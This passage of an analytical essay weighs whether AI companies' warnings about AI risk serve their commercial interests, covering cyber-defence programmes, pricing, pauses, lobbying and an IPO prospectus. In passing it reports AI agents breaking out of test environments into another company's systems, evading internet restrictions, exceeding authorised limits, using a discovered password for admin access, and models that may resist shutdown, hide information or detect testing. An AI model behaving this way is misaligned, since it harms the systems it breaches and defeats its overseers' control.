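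The scientific evidence also influenced DuPont. In early March 1988 its chairman was still telling senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month a panel led by NASA reported that the ozone layer had thinned over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Profit may explain why DuPont was ready to accept the panel's findings, but not why it changed its position that month.

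Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro outside the United States, ran advertisements in British newspapers in January 2018 saying it was trying to give up cigarettes. In 2021 its chief executive, Jacek Olczak, urged the British government to ban cigarettes within a decade. By then the company sold IQOS, a device that heats tobacco without burning it, and still sold hundreds of billions of cigarettes a year. Smoking was already declining in many rich countries, so a ban would hurt a company with a replacement less than a company without one.

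Philip Morris was right that cigarettes are harmful, as doctors had been saying for half a century, but some of its claims about its IQOS device were doubtful. In 2020 the FDA allowed the company to tell Americans that switching completely to IQOS reduces their exposure to harmful chemicals, but not that it reduces their risk of disease, because the evidence did not yet support that.

Reckitt, DuPont and Philip Morris all warned about a product whose profits were shrinking or under threat when they had a more promising one to sell. Each company could expect to gain if people believed its warning, so the warnings look like statements against interest only if one ignores the new product. The warnings could still be accurate, because selling a substitute doesn't change the hazard. Any exaggeration may be about how well the substitute works or how urgently everyone must buy it, and listeners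 who check only whether the hazard exists will miss it.

### Glasswing and Daybreak

AI developers now sell defences against what AI can do. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners, along with the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to groups that protect open-source software.

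Glasswing soon became part of Anthropic's ordinary business. The company added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. In August it put the successor model into its commercial product Claude Security and set up a $35 million fund for open-source software (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). In October it moved the members into one tier of a larger programme, to which any qualified security team can apply (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026, October update). Since June the public has also been able to use models of the same class under the name Claude Fable, with safeguards that block or limit risky uses. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) noted that the first of these came out just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares.

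OpenAI launched its own defence programme, Daybreak, in May. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* described it as a direct challenge to Mythos. The programme has two levels. Daybreak Blue uses OpenAI's general models for common defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive jobs, such as testing whether an attack would succeed. By September, 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval to use Daybreak.

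Both companies publish prices per token, a fragment of text usually a little shorter than a word, and charge more for text the model writes than for text it reads. The table lists prices from Anthropic's Glasswing terms, Anthropic's page for *Claude Mythos 5.2* and a September price list from OpenAI. The last column gives the cost of a hypothetical security review in which the model reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million.

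| Model and date | Per million tokens read | Per million tokens written | Example review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | $25 | $125 | $375 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | $8 | $40 | $120 |
| Daybreak Blue, September 2026 | $4 | $20 | $60 |
| Daybreak Red, September 2026 | $12.50 | $75 | $200 |

The models are not equally capable, so the cheapest may need more tokens to do the same job. Still, the price of Anthropic's restricted model fell by 68 percent in about seven months, perhaps partly because the newer model is cheaper to run. A racketeer with no competitors would have had less need to pass on the saving. By Tilly's test of price, the two companies look more like legitimate protectors than racketeers.

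On 3 September, OpenAI predicted in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" within months. It then made its largest offer, committing $1 billion to help water companies, electricity suppliers, local governments, small banks and similar organisations defend themselves. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that such organisations have long lacked the money and staff for security, and that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, announced the plan to 300 security leaders at the company's headquarters.

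Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak* points out that the billion is credit against OpenAI's own products, which the company wants customers to use within six months. The credit costs OpenAI only what it costs to run the model, which may be well below the list price. It also works as a free sample, because a water company that spends six months building its security checks around Daybreak will find it inconvenient to change supplier when the credit runs out. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) already sets the later terms for American governments, offering them Blue at half price until the end of 2028 and Red at the full commercial rate. The help may still be valuable, since a small utility with no security staff is better off with a free sample than with nothing.

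Security companies also share in the sales. More than 35 products and services from OpenAI's partners use its cyber models. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, a directory of these partners, includes an offer from the security company Abnormal to "Detect & Contain Rogue AI in the Cloud". CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks sell services built on OpenAI's models and were also launch partners in Glasswing. These companies are ordinary sellers of protection, and they gain from alarm about AI whichever developer raises it. Andrew Ng made a related point in The Batch about businesses that help AI companies comply with regulations, and he thought a prominent backer of SB-1047, a proposed California safety law, had this kind of conflict of interest.

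Early access can also give customers an advantage over their competitors. Lane called this kind of advantage a protection rent. In Tilly's example, a merchant pays his prince 10 pounds for safe access to world markets while his foreign competitors pay theirs 15, which gives him a protection rent of 5 pounds. A large bank that could search its systems with Mythos months before smaller banks had a head start against a danger they all faced. OpenAI's credits for community banks reduce this advantage and bring in customers who might otherwise have bought nothing.

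### Does the remedy work?

Buyers can check some of what they get from these programmes, unlike a manager who ordered a complete Y2K overhaul. If a model flags a possible flaw, a programmer can try to reproduce it, repair it and test the repair. OpenAI reported in November, on its sales page for *Daybreak*, that its work on 65 open-source projects had produced 1,885 possible flaws and 661 patches, of which the projects' maintainers had accepted 458. These are OpenAI's own counts, but the maintainers decide which patches to accept and have no obvious reason to accept useless ones.

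The number of possible flaws is a poor measure of danger. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes a similar search of the company's own systems, involving more than 250 staff. Duplicates made up 37 percent of the findings, and OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, reproduced only 19.5 percent on running software. Some of the others may be real, since a test can fail for many reasons. But a company that advertised the first count would make software sound far more dangerous than the later checks could confirm, much as security firms once over-reported phishing websites. Gizmodo's *The Solution to AI Doing Bad Cybercrimes Is Even More AI* quotes Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the widely used program cURL, who says language models are very good at finding bugs but "not super good" at judging how serious they are.

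Customers also act as if many of the findings are real. Gizmodo reports that companies with access to the newest models began releasing far more patches, including nearly 1,450 from Oracle in one month. None of these counts can show whether an attacker would have found a particular flaw first, so in that respect the remedy is still a credence good.

### The developer as the attacker

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 strengthened the case for buying protection from AI. During a security test, a group of the company's agents broke out of its research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The following month, in *The Defender's Window*, Brockman called the incident a preview of what ordinary attackers would soon be able to do. He told organisations to act at once and listed ten steps, several of which involved OpenAI's Codex or Daybreak. He added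 that "there are plenty of competitors" whose tools they could consider.

Gizmodo found it unsurprising that OpenAI's advice included buying more AI, but conceded that Brockman might be right. A company whose product has just attacked another company is offering everyone else a defence, which fits the wording of Tilly's definition almost exactly. The threat does not fit, however, because OpenAI did not send its agents to frighten a reluctant customer. It published an account of the incident, and nobody who declines Daybreak has to fear punishment from OpenAI.

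Brockman's essay can be assessed the way the Supreme Court assessed Reginald Harris's confession, by judging each statement separately. Brockman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do in the real world. If people believe this, the company could lose customers and face a lawsuit, so the admission deserves some extra credence. His advice that every security team should start using an AI agent carries no such risk for OpenAI, so it needs separate support.

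### Whose model is the danger?

The attack Brockman's essay describes came from OpenAI's agents, but the danger he tells readers to prepare for comes mainly from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision. He thought these were only a few months behind the most advanced models, and expected a new one at the end of August to make the danger much worse. Reasoning from OpenAI's agents to open-weight models is reasonable if the lag really is that short, but a reader who missed the shift might take evidence about OpenAI's agents as evidence about other developers' agents.

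A developer's warning may concern the model it is selling, a model it expects to build, a competitor's model or AI in general. The easiest way to tell which of these dangers come from outside is to imagine that the company closed tomorrow. Any danger that would remain is an outside threat, and the company's relation to it is like a locksmith's to burglars.

A warning about the model on sale usually fails this test. Anthropic sells Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations because, as it states next to the prices, the model could help people carry out cyberattacks or make dangerous weapons. If Anthropic stopped running the model, nobody could misuse it unless someone had stolen a copy.

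Warnings about a developer's own future models are also warnings about its own product, although companies often describe these models as if their arrival were outside anyone's control. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published in June, Anthropic predicted that releases of frontier models, the most capable ones, would become "increasingly high-stakes". It also wrote that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release of models with such hacking ability and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. Anthropic will decide whether to build and release its own next model, but it cannot decide for OpenAI or Google, so its prediction is partly about an outside threat.

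A competitor's model passes the test most clearly. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* warns about attackers who abuse open-weight models and directs readers to Daybreak. This is ordinary selling of protection, and readers can treat it like a warning from an antivirus company. But the threat is not entirely external, because OpenAI has published some open-weight models itself. Frontier developers may also hasten the attacks they warn about by showing other developers what is possible.

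Warnings about AI in general combine all these dangers. In August OpenAI and more than 150 other organisations signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter that blames the coming attacks on "models around the world". The signatories ask governments to pay for cyber defence and to give hospitals, water companies and local authorities capable AI, and some of them would receive that money. The phrase does not show how much of the danger comes from the companies that signed, yet that determines whether a government should subsidise them, restrict them or do both.

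Glasswing can look like a warning about an outside threat or about Anthropic's own product. Parmy Olson, in The Straits Times, described it as a way to ensure that Mythos could not hack important software once Anthropic released it. On that reading, Anthropic was selling protection against its own product and could have removed the danger by keeping the model private. Anthropic stressed the head start that the project would give defenders. That makes sense if other developers were about to build something similar, because keeping Mythos private would then only have delayed the danger. OpenAI began offering its own cyber models to selected defenders within weeks, which suggests that Anthropic was right about this, though OpenAI restricted them too.

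### The careful developer

Some developers extend this reasoning to their whole business. Anthropic has long presented its work as a bet that powerful AI is coming whether or not it takes part, and that the world is safer with cautious companies at the frontier. The argument has four steps:

1. Somebody will build dangerous AI even if this company does not.
2. The danger is smaller if a careful developer is among the leaders, because it can study the most advanced models, give defenders early access and influence the rules.
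3. Staying among the leaders costs a great deal of money.
4. The company should therefore sell its products and raise capital.

If the first step is true, closing the company would leave nearly all the danger in place. The developer is then selling protection from other developers. Anthropic made this case to investors when it filed to sell shares. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the company presented the sale as a step towards reducing AI's risks, and its founders wrote that they had started the company largely to help the world realise AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. The article describes the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential as "in some ways" Anthropic's main selling point.

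The first step is plausible, because several large companies are building frontier models, and if one stopped, its customers could move to another the same day. The step is also a claim about competitors, like Kennedy's claim in 1960 that the Soviet Union led in missiles. Voters in 1960 could not count Soviet missiles, but anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model and measure how far it trails the leading models. Outsiders can therefore test part of the argument, but not what a competitor would do if the careful developer had never existed.

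The second step is harder to establish, because a new competitor may make the others hurry. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20 percent if a careless developer leads and 10 percent if a careful one does. Without the careful company, a careless one is certain to lead. With it, the careful company has a 40 percent chance of leading, and the overall risk is:

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%

The careful company has reduced the risk by 4 percentage points. But suppose the extra competition leaves everyone less time for testing, which adds 5 points to the risk whoever leads. The total risk is then 21 percent, one point higher than it would have been without the careful company. These figures are invented, and nobody has reliable ones, but they show how a company can be more careful than all its competitors and still increase the danger by joining them.

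Every developer can also make this argument about the others. If each of five companies builds because it believes the other four will, each is right about the others, partly because all five believe it. An agreement to slow down could then leave them all better off, but none can safely slow down alone. A company that takes the argument seriously therefore has a reason to seek such an agreement as well as to compete, and Anthropic's conditional offer to support a worldwide pause is at least consistent with this.

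Investors and customers struggle to judge whether a developer's care has made any difference, for the same reason that managers could not judge their Y2K consultants. The developer can therefore make its own caution seem more valuable by exaggerating how reckless its competitors are. This is the kind of exaggeration to expect from a seller of protection, and it requires no false statement about the developer's own models.

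A burglary next door brings a locksmith new customers, but a careful AI developer has reason to fear its competitors' failures. Anthropic warned investors that a serious accident involving "any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models had caused no harm.

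## Whether AI developers' warnings follow their interests

Outsiders cannot see whether an AI company's executives mean what they say, but they can see who warns, when, and what they give up. Executives who deliberately exaggerated to make money would leave a recognisable pattern, somewhat different from the one left by executives who believed their warnings.

### What deliberate inflation predicts

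If raising alarm about AI were profitable, the head of every company with a lot to gain from AI would do it, because competitors quickly copy a sales message that works. They would warn most when they needed money, such as in the months before a share sale, and stop when legislators were ready to act. A company that did not believe its own warning would not delay a profitable product over it, and would support only laws that hurt its competitors more than itself.

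Sincere executives would have started warning about danger before they had anything to sell, and would continue when it hurt them. But like insincere ones, they may also talk about danger during a share sale, when every journalist is asking about it, and may soften their language when investors complain.

Acts that cost money are more informative than words. A costly signal is an act that is worth its price only if the actor believes what the act implies. Suppose a two-week pause in training costs a company $200 million in delayed sales. If the company thinks continuing has a 5 percent chance of causing a $10 billion accident, the pause saves it an expected $500 million, so it pauses. If it puts the chance at 0.1 percent, the pause saves only $10 million, so it keeps training. But even at 0.1 percent, the company would pause if the pause also brought it more than $190 million in goodwill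 or legal protection. Observers therefore have to consider these other benefits before treating a pause as evidence that the company believes in the danger.

### Who gives the warnings

In 2023 and 2024, most heads of large technology companies played down the danger. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence arriving. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, said in December 2023 that AI was much more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, praised the technology in his April 2024 letter to shareholders without mentioning extinction. Tim Cook of Apple, asked on television about extinction, called for regulation but did not answer the question. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and in April 2024 he said that nothing his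 industry would work on in the next year came close to such risks. By late 2024 Elon Musk was the only serving head of a very large technology company who had explicitly said that AI might end humanity.

Nvidia makes most of the chips that developers use to train large models, so its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had more reason than almost anyone to make AI seem powerful. Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. But in November 2023, Huang told The New Yorker that AI was like a microwave oven and that he had never worried about it.

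Zuckerberg seems to have thought that alarm about AI would hurt his company. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, and brought Facebook researchers to help. He did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by rushing into AI. The meeting is better evidence of his views than a public speech, because he was not trying to impress customers or investors.

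Critics can reply that these companies were already rich, while OpenAI and Anthropic were young and needed capital, staff and attention. That limits the inflation argument to start-ups, but Mistral, a French start-up that also had to raise money, did not adopt the same message. Mistral and Meta released open-weight models, which a frightened government might ban, while OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sold access to models they kept on their own computers. The warnings therefore followed the companies' interests to some extent. Founders' beliefs could produce the same pattern, since someone who fears AI may kill everyone is unlikely to found a company that gives its models away.

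Some AI developers' warnings predate their companies. In February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI was founded, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI began as a non-profit, so he was not preparing to sell shares in it, although he would soon need donors and researchers.

By September 2026 more of the industry's leaders were warning about AI. Boston 25 News reported that Dario Amodei warned that month that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* reported that he also called for a coordinated slowdown, and that Altman and Musk echoed him. Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, but pointed out that Meta had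 delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported.

A call for everyone to slow down together can be in a company's interest. If two companies each spend $50 billion a year trying to overtake each other and end up with half the market each, both would save $20 billion a year by agreeing to spend $30 billion instead. Anthropic would save less than in this example, because it would still have to pay for computers it had already committed to, even if it trained new models more slowly. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion and quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company cannot cancel most of its cloud contracts.

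### When the warnings come

The table compares some of Altman's and Amodei's best-known statements with what their companies were raising at the time.

| Date | Statement | Fundraising |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Altman calls superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity | OpenAI does not exist yet |
| September 2024 | Altman's essay "The Intelligence Age" does not mention extinction | OpenAI raises $6.6 billion the following month |
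| October 2024 | Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" describes how good a future with AI could be | Anthropic is looking for investors |
| September 2025 | Amodei puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent | Anthropic has just raised $13 billion |
| January 2026 | Amodei warns that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs | A private funding round was under way in December |
| September 2026 | Amodei calls for a slowdown | Anthropic is preparing to list its shares |

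The 2024 essays contradict the prediction that executives warn most when they need money. Amodei wrote 14,000 words about the benefits of AI while Anthropic was seeking investors, partly because he wanted to correct his reputation as a "doomer". He gave the 25 percent figure, reported in Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, after Anthropic had closed its funding round. In December 2025, with another round under way, he presented safety mainly as a benefit to customers. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he told Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster.

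In 2015 Altman joked that AI would probably end the world but there would be great companies in the meantime. By November 2023 he was saying he did not think humanity would go extinct. This change of tone has at least two explanations. A cynic could argue that he used fear to attract money and talent to a new organisation, then dropped it once OpenAI had a product to protect. Or he may have found, as OpenAI's models improved, that they were easier to control than he had expected. Either way, he was talking less about extinction when OpenAI was raising far more money than it had in 2015.

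The warnings of 2026 fit the prediction better. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus, and Amodei called for a slowdown three months later. But AI companies raise money so often that many warnings will coincide with fundraising by chance. If a company spends eight months of every year raising money, two-thirds of the warnings it gives at random times will fall in those months. The companies also had news to respond to. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) notes that Anthropic's agents had also hacked other companies.

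Musk and Altman, the other two executives who called for a slowdown, had less reason than Amodei to join in the September warnings if these were meant to sell new shares to the public. Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had already listed its shares in June, and Altman was moving away from a listing. However, all three companies still benefited from investors' confidence in AI.

Anthropic became quieter once its filing was public, possibly because the law restricts what companies can say while they are selling shares. It cited those rules when it declined to answer questions for the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Amodei spoke again on 19 November, at the ceremony that opened the first day of trading, and promised that Anthropic would train and release its systems only as fast as it could be confident they were safe. Anthropic had set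 the price of its shares the day before, so the speech could not have raised that price.

### Pauses, delays and a broken pledge

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports a two-week pause in the final training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company delayed its largest planned run of such training until 28 August. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI announced a wider pause in September, covering the training and use of its most capable models, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Anthropic wrote in August that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

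These pauses delayed work in a fiercely competitive market, so they were probably expensive. But both companies' agents had already broken into other organisations' computers, which was reason to pause even for a company that didn't expect extinction, just as a chemical plant shuts down for repairs after a leak. The pauses also gave the companies some legal protection. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI would have had a weaker defence if it had kept training in the same way. The pauses are therefore good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic thought they had lost control of some of their agents, but weak evidence that the companies expect extinction.

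OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Los Angeles Times reported that the model had performed poorly in safety evaluations, and Reuters reported that it did not reliably stay within the limits its users had authorised. OpenAI gave up sales by withholding it. But an agent that exceeds its instructions is defective, like a car with bad brakes, and a company would delay such a product to protect its reputation even if it had never warned anyone about AI.

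Altman also postponed OpenAI's listing, probably until 2027, after the Hugging Face attack. This caution may not have been expensive. The Indian Express' *Anthropic targets valuation of up to $1.4 trillion for blockbuster IPO* reports that several companies delayed listings that autumn because they would have had to accept lower valuations. OpenAI could also still raise money privately. It had recently secured $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, below the $1.5 trillion it had wanted, according to CNA's *Anthropic eyes $1.4 trillion IPO valuation*.

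Anthropic's decision to drop a promise to pause is what we would expect if it were deliberately inflating its warnings. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets for its own development of dangerous models, had committed it to stop if it lacked adequate safeguards. The newsletter Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* that a new version, published in February 2026, removed this commitment, so that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A promise to stop is easy to make while dangerous models are years away, and Anthropic withdrew it as its models were becoming more dangerous.

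A sincere developer might have done the same. If competitors would overtake Anthropic during a pause, stopping alone might cost it a fortune without making anyone safer. But Anthropic knew about its competitors when it made the promise. Thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators without waiting for others, but will not otherwise slow down on its own. Amodei sounded firmer in his speech on the first day of trading, when he ruled out bending to business or political pressure. Outsiders will be able to judge that promise when a competitor releases a better model and Anthropic has to decide whether to delay its own.

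Anthropic has more clearly suffered for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models to run fully autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon later labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but that a divided appeals court upheld the label in September. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or avoid its products. Its stand may also have won it admirers, but a company that cared only about sales would probably have settled. However, the dispute is about what governments might do with AI, so it is only indirect evidence of what Anthropic believes about machines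 escaping human control.

Spending is another sign of how seriously a company takes a danger. Anthropic said about 6 percent of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. That seems low for a company whose chief executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent. But some safety work needs many researchers and little computing power, and Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety.

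### Which laws they support

A company that warned about AI in order to burden its competitors would support laws that cost them more than they cost the company. California's SB 1047 provided a fairly direct test in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it, although the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had signed the statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. It mainly affected large companies, so it would have done little to protect them from small competitors. OpenAI's opposition therefore counts against the idea that it warned in order to burden competitors, but it also suggests that the company was unwilling to accept binding rules against the danger it described.

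Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, then concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a later California law on transparency. Both positions fit its warnings, but they may also have suited its business. Anthropic already published safety reports, so a law requiring them would cost it little. A rule about shutting models down would have raised Meta's costs more than Anthropic's, because Anthropic can shut down a model running on computers it controls, while Meta cannot recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded.

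Musk also supported SB 1047, although it would have covered his company, xAI. His support was consistent with his warnings about AI over the previous decade. But he was suing OpenAI at the time, and a law that slowed the leading developer might have helped xAI, a younger company, catch up.

In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. By then its agents had attacked another company, and new laws were more likely whatever OpenAI said. A company that expects regulation has good reason to help write it. Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik argues that the system the big AI companies have proposed amounts to self-regulation.

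### What the prospectus had to include

Anthropic gave its most formal warning in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October. A company must file an S-1 before it first sells shares to the American public. Anthropic devoted 93 of the filing's 335 pages to risk factors, and warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

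The law requires disclosure of material risks. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Supreme Court ruled in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that when an event may never happen, courts should weigh both its probability and its size. A 1 percent chance of a $1.5 trillion company losing its entire value is an expected loss of $15 billion, so lawyers cannot leave out a catastrophe just because it is unlikely.

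The Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if a registration statement contains a false statement of material fact or omits a material fact it should have included. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and the company cannot defend itself by showing that it was careful. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they show they investigated properly. Anthropic and its founders eventually sold about 979 million shares at $83 each. If a hidden danger then came to light and the price fell to $50, buyers could claim up to $33 a share, or about $32 billion.

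A printed warning greatly weakens such a claim, because investors who read about a danger and bought anyway cannot easily argue that the company hid it. Courts have also held that clear warnings can protect a company whose optimistic forecasts turn out to be wrong. Congress strengthened that protection in 1995 but excluded initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public, so Anthropic would have to rely on the older court decisions.

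Like the Y2K consultants, Anthropic's lawyers therefore had a reason to lean towards the stronger warning, but in Anthropic's case the people who might sue were the company's own shareholders.

By October Anthropic could hardly have left extinction out of a document that its officers and directors would sign. Amodei and Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, had both discussed the odds in public, and any lawyer suing over the omission could have quoted them. The State of AI, a website about the industry, argued in September that existential risk had been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic to discuss until it had to put the risk in such a document. The signatures made Anthropic more accountable for the warning, but it had a legal reason to include the warning whether or not its directors believed it.

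Federal appeals judges have allowed lawsuits against companies that presented a risk as hypothetical when it had already happened. This may be why Anthropic gave details of its own failures. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, the company disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. One used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, then changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

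### Reading 93 pages of risks

The length of the risk section is weak evidence of how dangerous Anthropic thinks AI is, although it received a lot of attention. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, who says companies commonly list a wide range of risks before going public. Anthropic used 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta, then called Facebook, in 2012. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400, and few people think quantum computers threaten human survival. Much of Anthropic's section covers ordinary business problems, such as keeping key staff, paying for computing power and relying on a few large customers.

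Anthropic told investors that its models might resist being shut down, hide information or behave in ways resembling blackmail. The models also write a large share of Anthropic's code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect misalignment. Anthropic admitted that models may recognise when it is testing them, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It also warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident.

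These admissions are serious but milder than some of what Anthropic's staff had said before. Hubinger had written in September that the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The most widely quoted sentence in the prospectus says only that advanced systems could pose existential risks without adequate safeguards, particularly if people misused them or gave them great autonomy. Thezvi, who takes the danger of extinction seriously, thinks Anthropic played it down "quite a lot" and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. A reader with his views might find almost any prospectus too mild. Even so, if Anthropic thought talk of extinction excited investors, the prospectus was an obvious place to use it.

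Anthropic used much grander language about the benefits. It wrote of bringing forth "an age of miracles" and predicted that AI would transform the economy more than industrialisation, electricity and the internet had. It did use danger to sell the shares in one way, by presenting itself as the company that would help the world avoid that danger. But it also told investors that its success depended on having the most capable models, and that the models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures. Thezvi reports that Anthropic's main business plan is for its models to do more of the work of building their successors, and that it expects to lose to its competitors if this fails.

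How Anthropic divided control is also evidence about its intentions. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the directors, while the seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. This protects the founders from shareholders who might want them to release a model too early, but also from shareholders who might want them to be more careful. Many technology founders have kept control of companies that gave no warnings about their own products. Thezvi adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

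### What the share sale can show

The public offering, the largest in history, raised more than $81 billion for Anthropic and its founders. A private sale to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia raised another $26 billion, bringing the total to more than $107 billion. The shares were priced at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day of trading. Critics and defenders might disagree about whether investors bought the shares because of the warnings or despite them.

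Neither conclusion follows, because there is no otherwise identical company that kept quiet about extinction to compare Anthropic with. Investors had many other reasons to buy. Revenue had risen from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and few investors had previously been able to own part of a leading AI developer. A warning could have raised or lowered the company's value by $100 billion without this being obvious from the final price.

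The strong start was not unusual. The closing price was 17 percent above the offering price, while Ritter's figures put the average first-day rise for American offerings since 1980 at close to 19 percent. Banks often set the initial range low to attract bids. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic eyes $1.4 trillion IPO valuation*, Jeff Zell, an analyst at IPO Boutique, said that Anthropic had sought a valuation nearly 20 percent below expectations, which let investors bid it up.

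Expectations had also fallen since the summer, when bankers suggested that Anthropic might be worth $2 trillion. The top of the price range in November implied a value of about $1.4 trillion, counting all the shares the company had promised to employees and others, and the final price implied about $1.5 trillion. The fall does not show that the warnings hurt the company either, because the Nasdaq index had dropped more than 11 percent since early October and investors were worried about debt, the cost of computing power and a possible AI bubble.

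The warnings in the prospectus were also familiar to investors, who had heard Amodei talk about catastrophe for years. Newspapers had published the main points of a draft a month before the public filing. Economists usually measure the effect of news by how far a share price moves when the news comes out, but Anthropic's shares had no public price yet. People could bet on the company's value in prediction markets, and thezvi reports that the value implied by those bets fell by about 4 percent when third-quarter revenue was lower than bettors expected. A similar movement just after one of Amodei's warnings would be better evidence than the share sale, if no other important news came out at the same time.

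The sale could not have shown whether investors believed the worst warning, because extinction would destroy every other investment too. Suppose an investor expects $100 in Anthropic shares to become $112 in a year, and $100 in government bonds to become $105. If he then decides there is a 10 percent chance that everyone will die first, his expected return falls to $100.80 on the shares and $94.50 on the bonds, so he still prefers the shares. Thezvi makes the same point about Anthropic's shares and bonds, which would perform identically if AI killed everyone. An investor who thinks extinction is possible can therefore buy the shares without contradicting himself, although one who was certain of it might spend his money at once.

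Investors have more reason to care about smaller disasters that they would survive but that would lose them money. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times the more immediate question was what misbehaving models would mean for Anthropic's ability to grow. A hacked customer or a strict new law could hurt Anthropic without hurting the rest of an investor's savings.

The founders sold a little over 23 million shares, worth about $1.9 billion, but their remaining stakes were worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price. Every 1 percent change in the share price therefore gained or cost them about $1.5 billion on paper. This could have strongly influenced whether they gave warnings, but whether it encouraged or discouraged them depends on whether they expected warnings to raise or lower the price.

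### A hostile public

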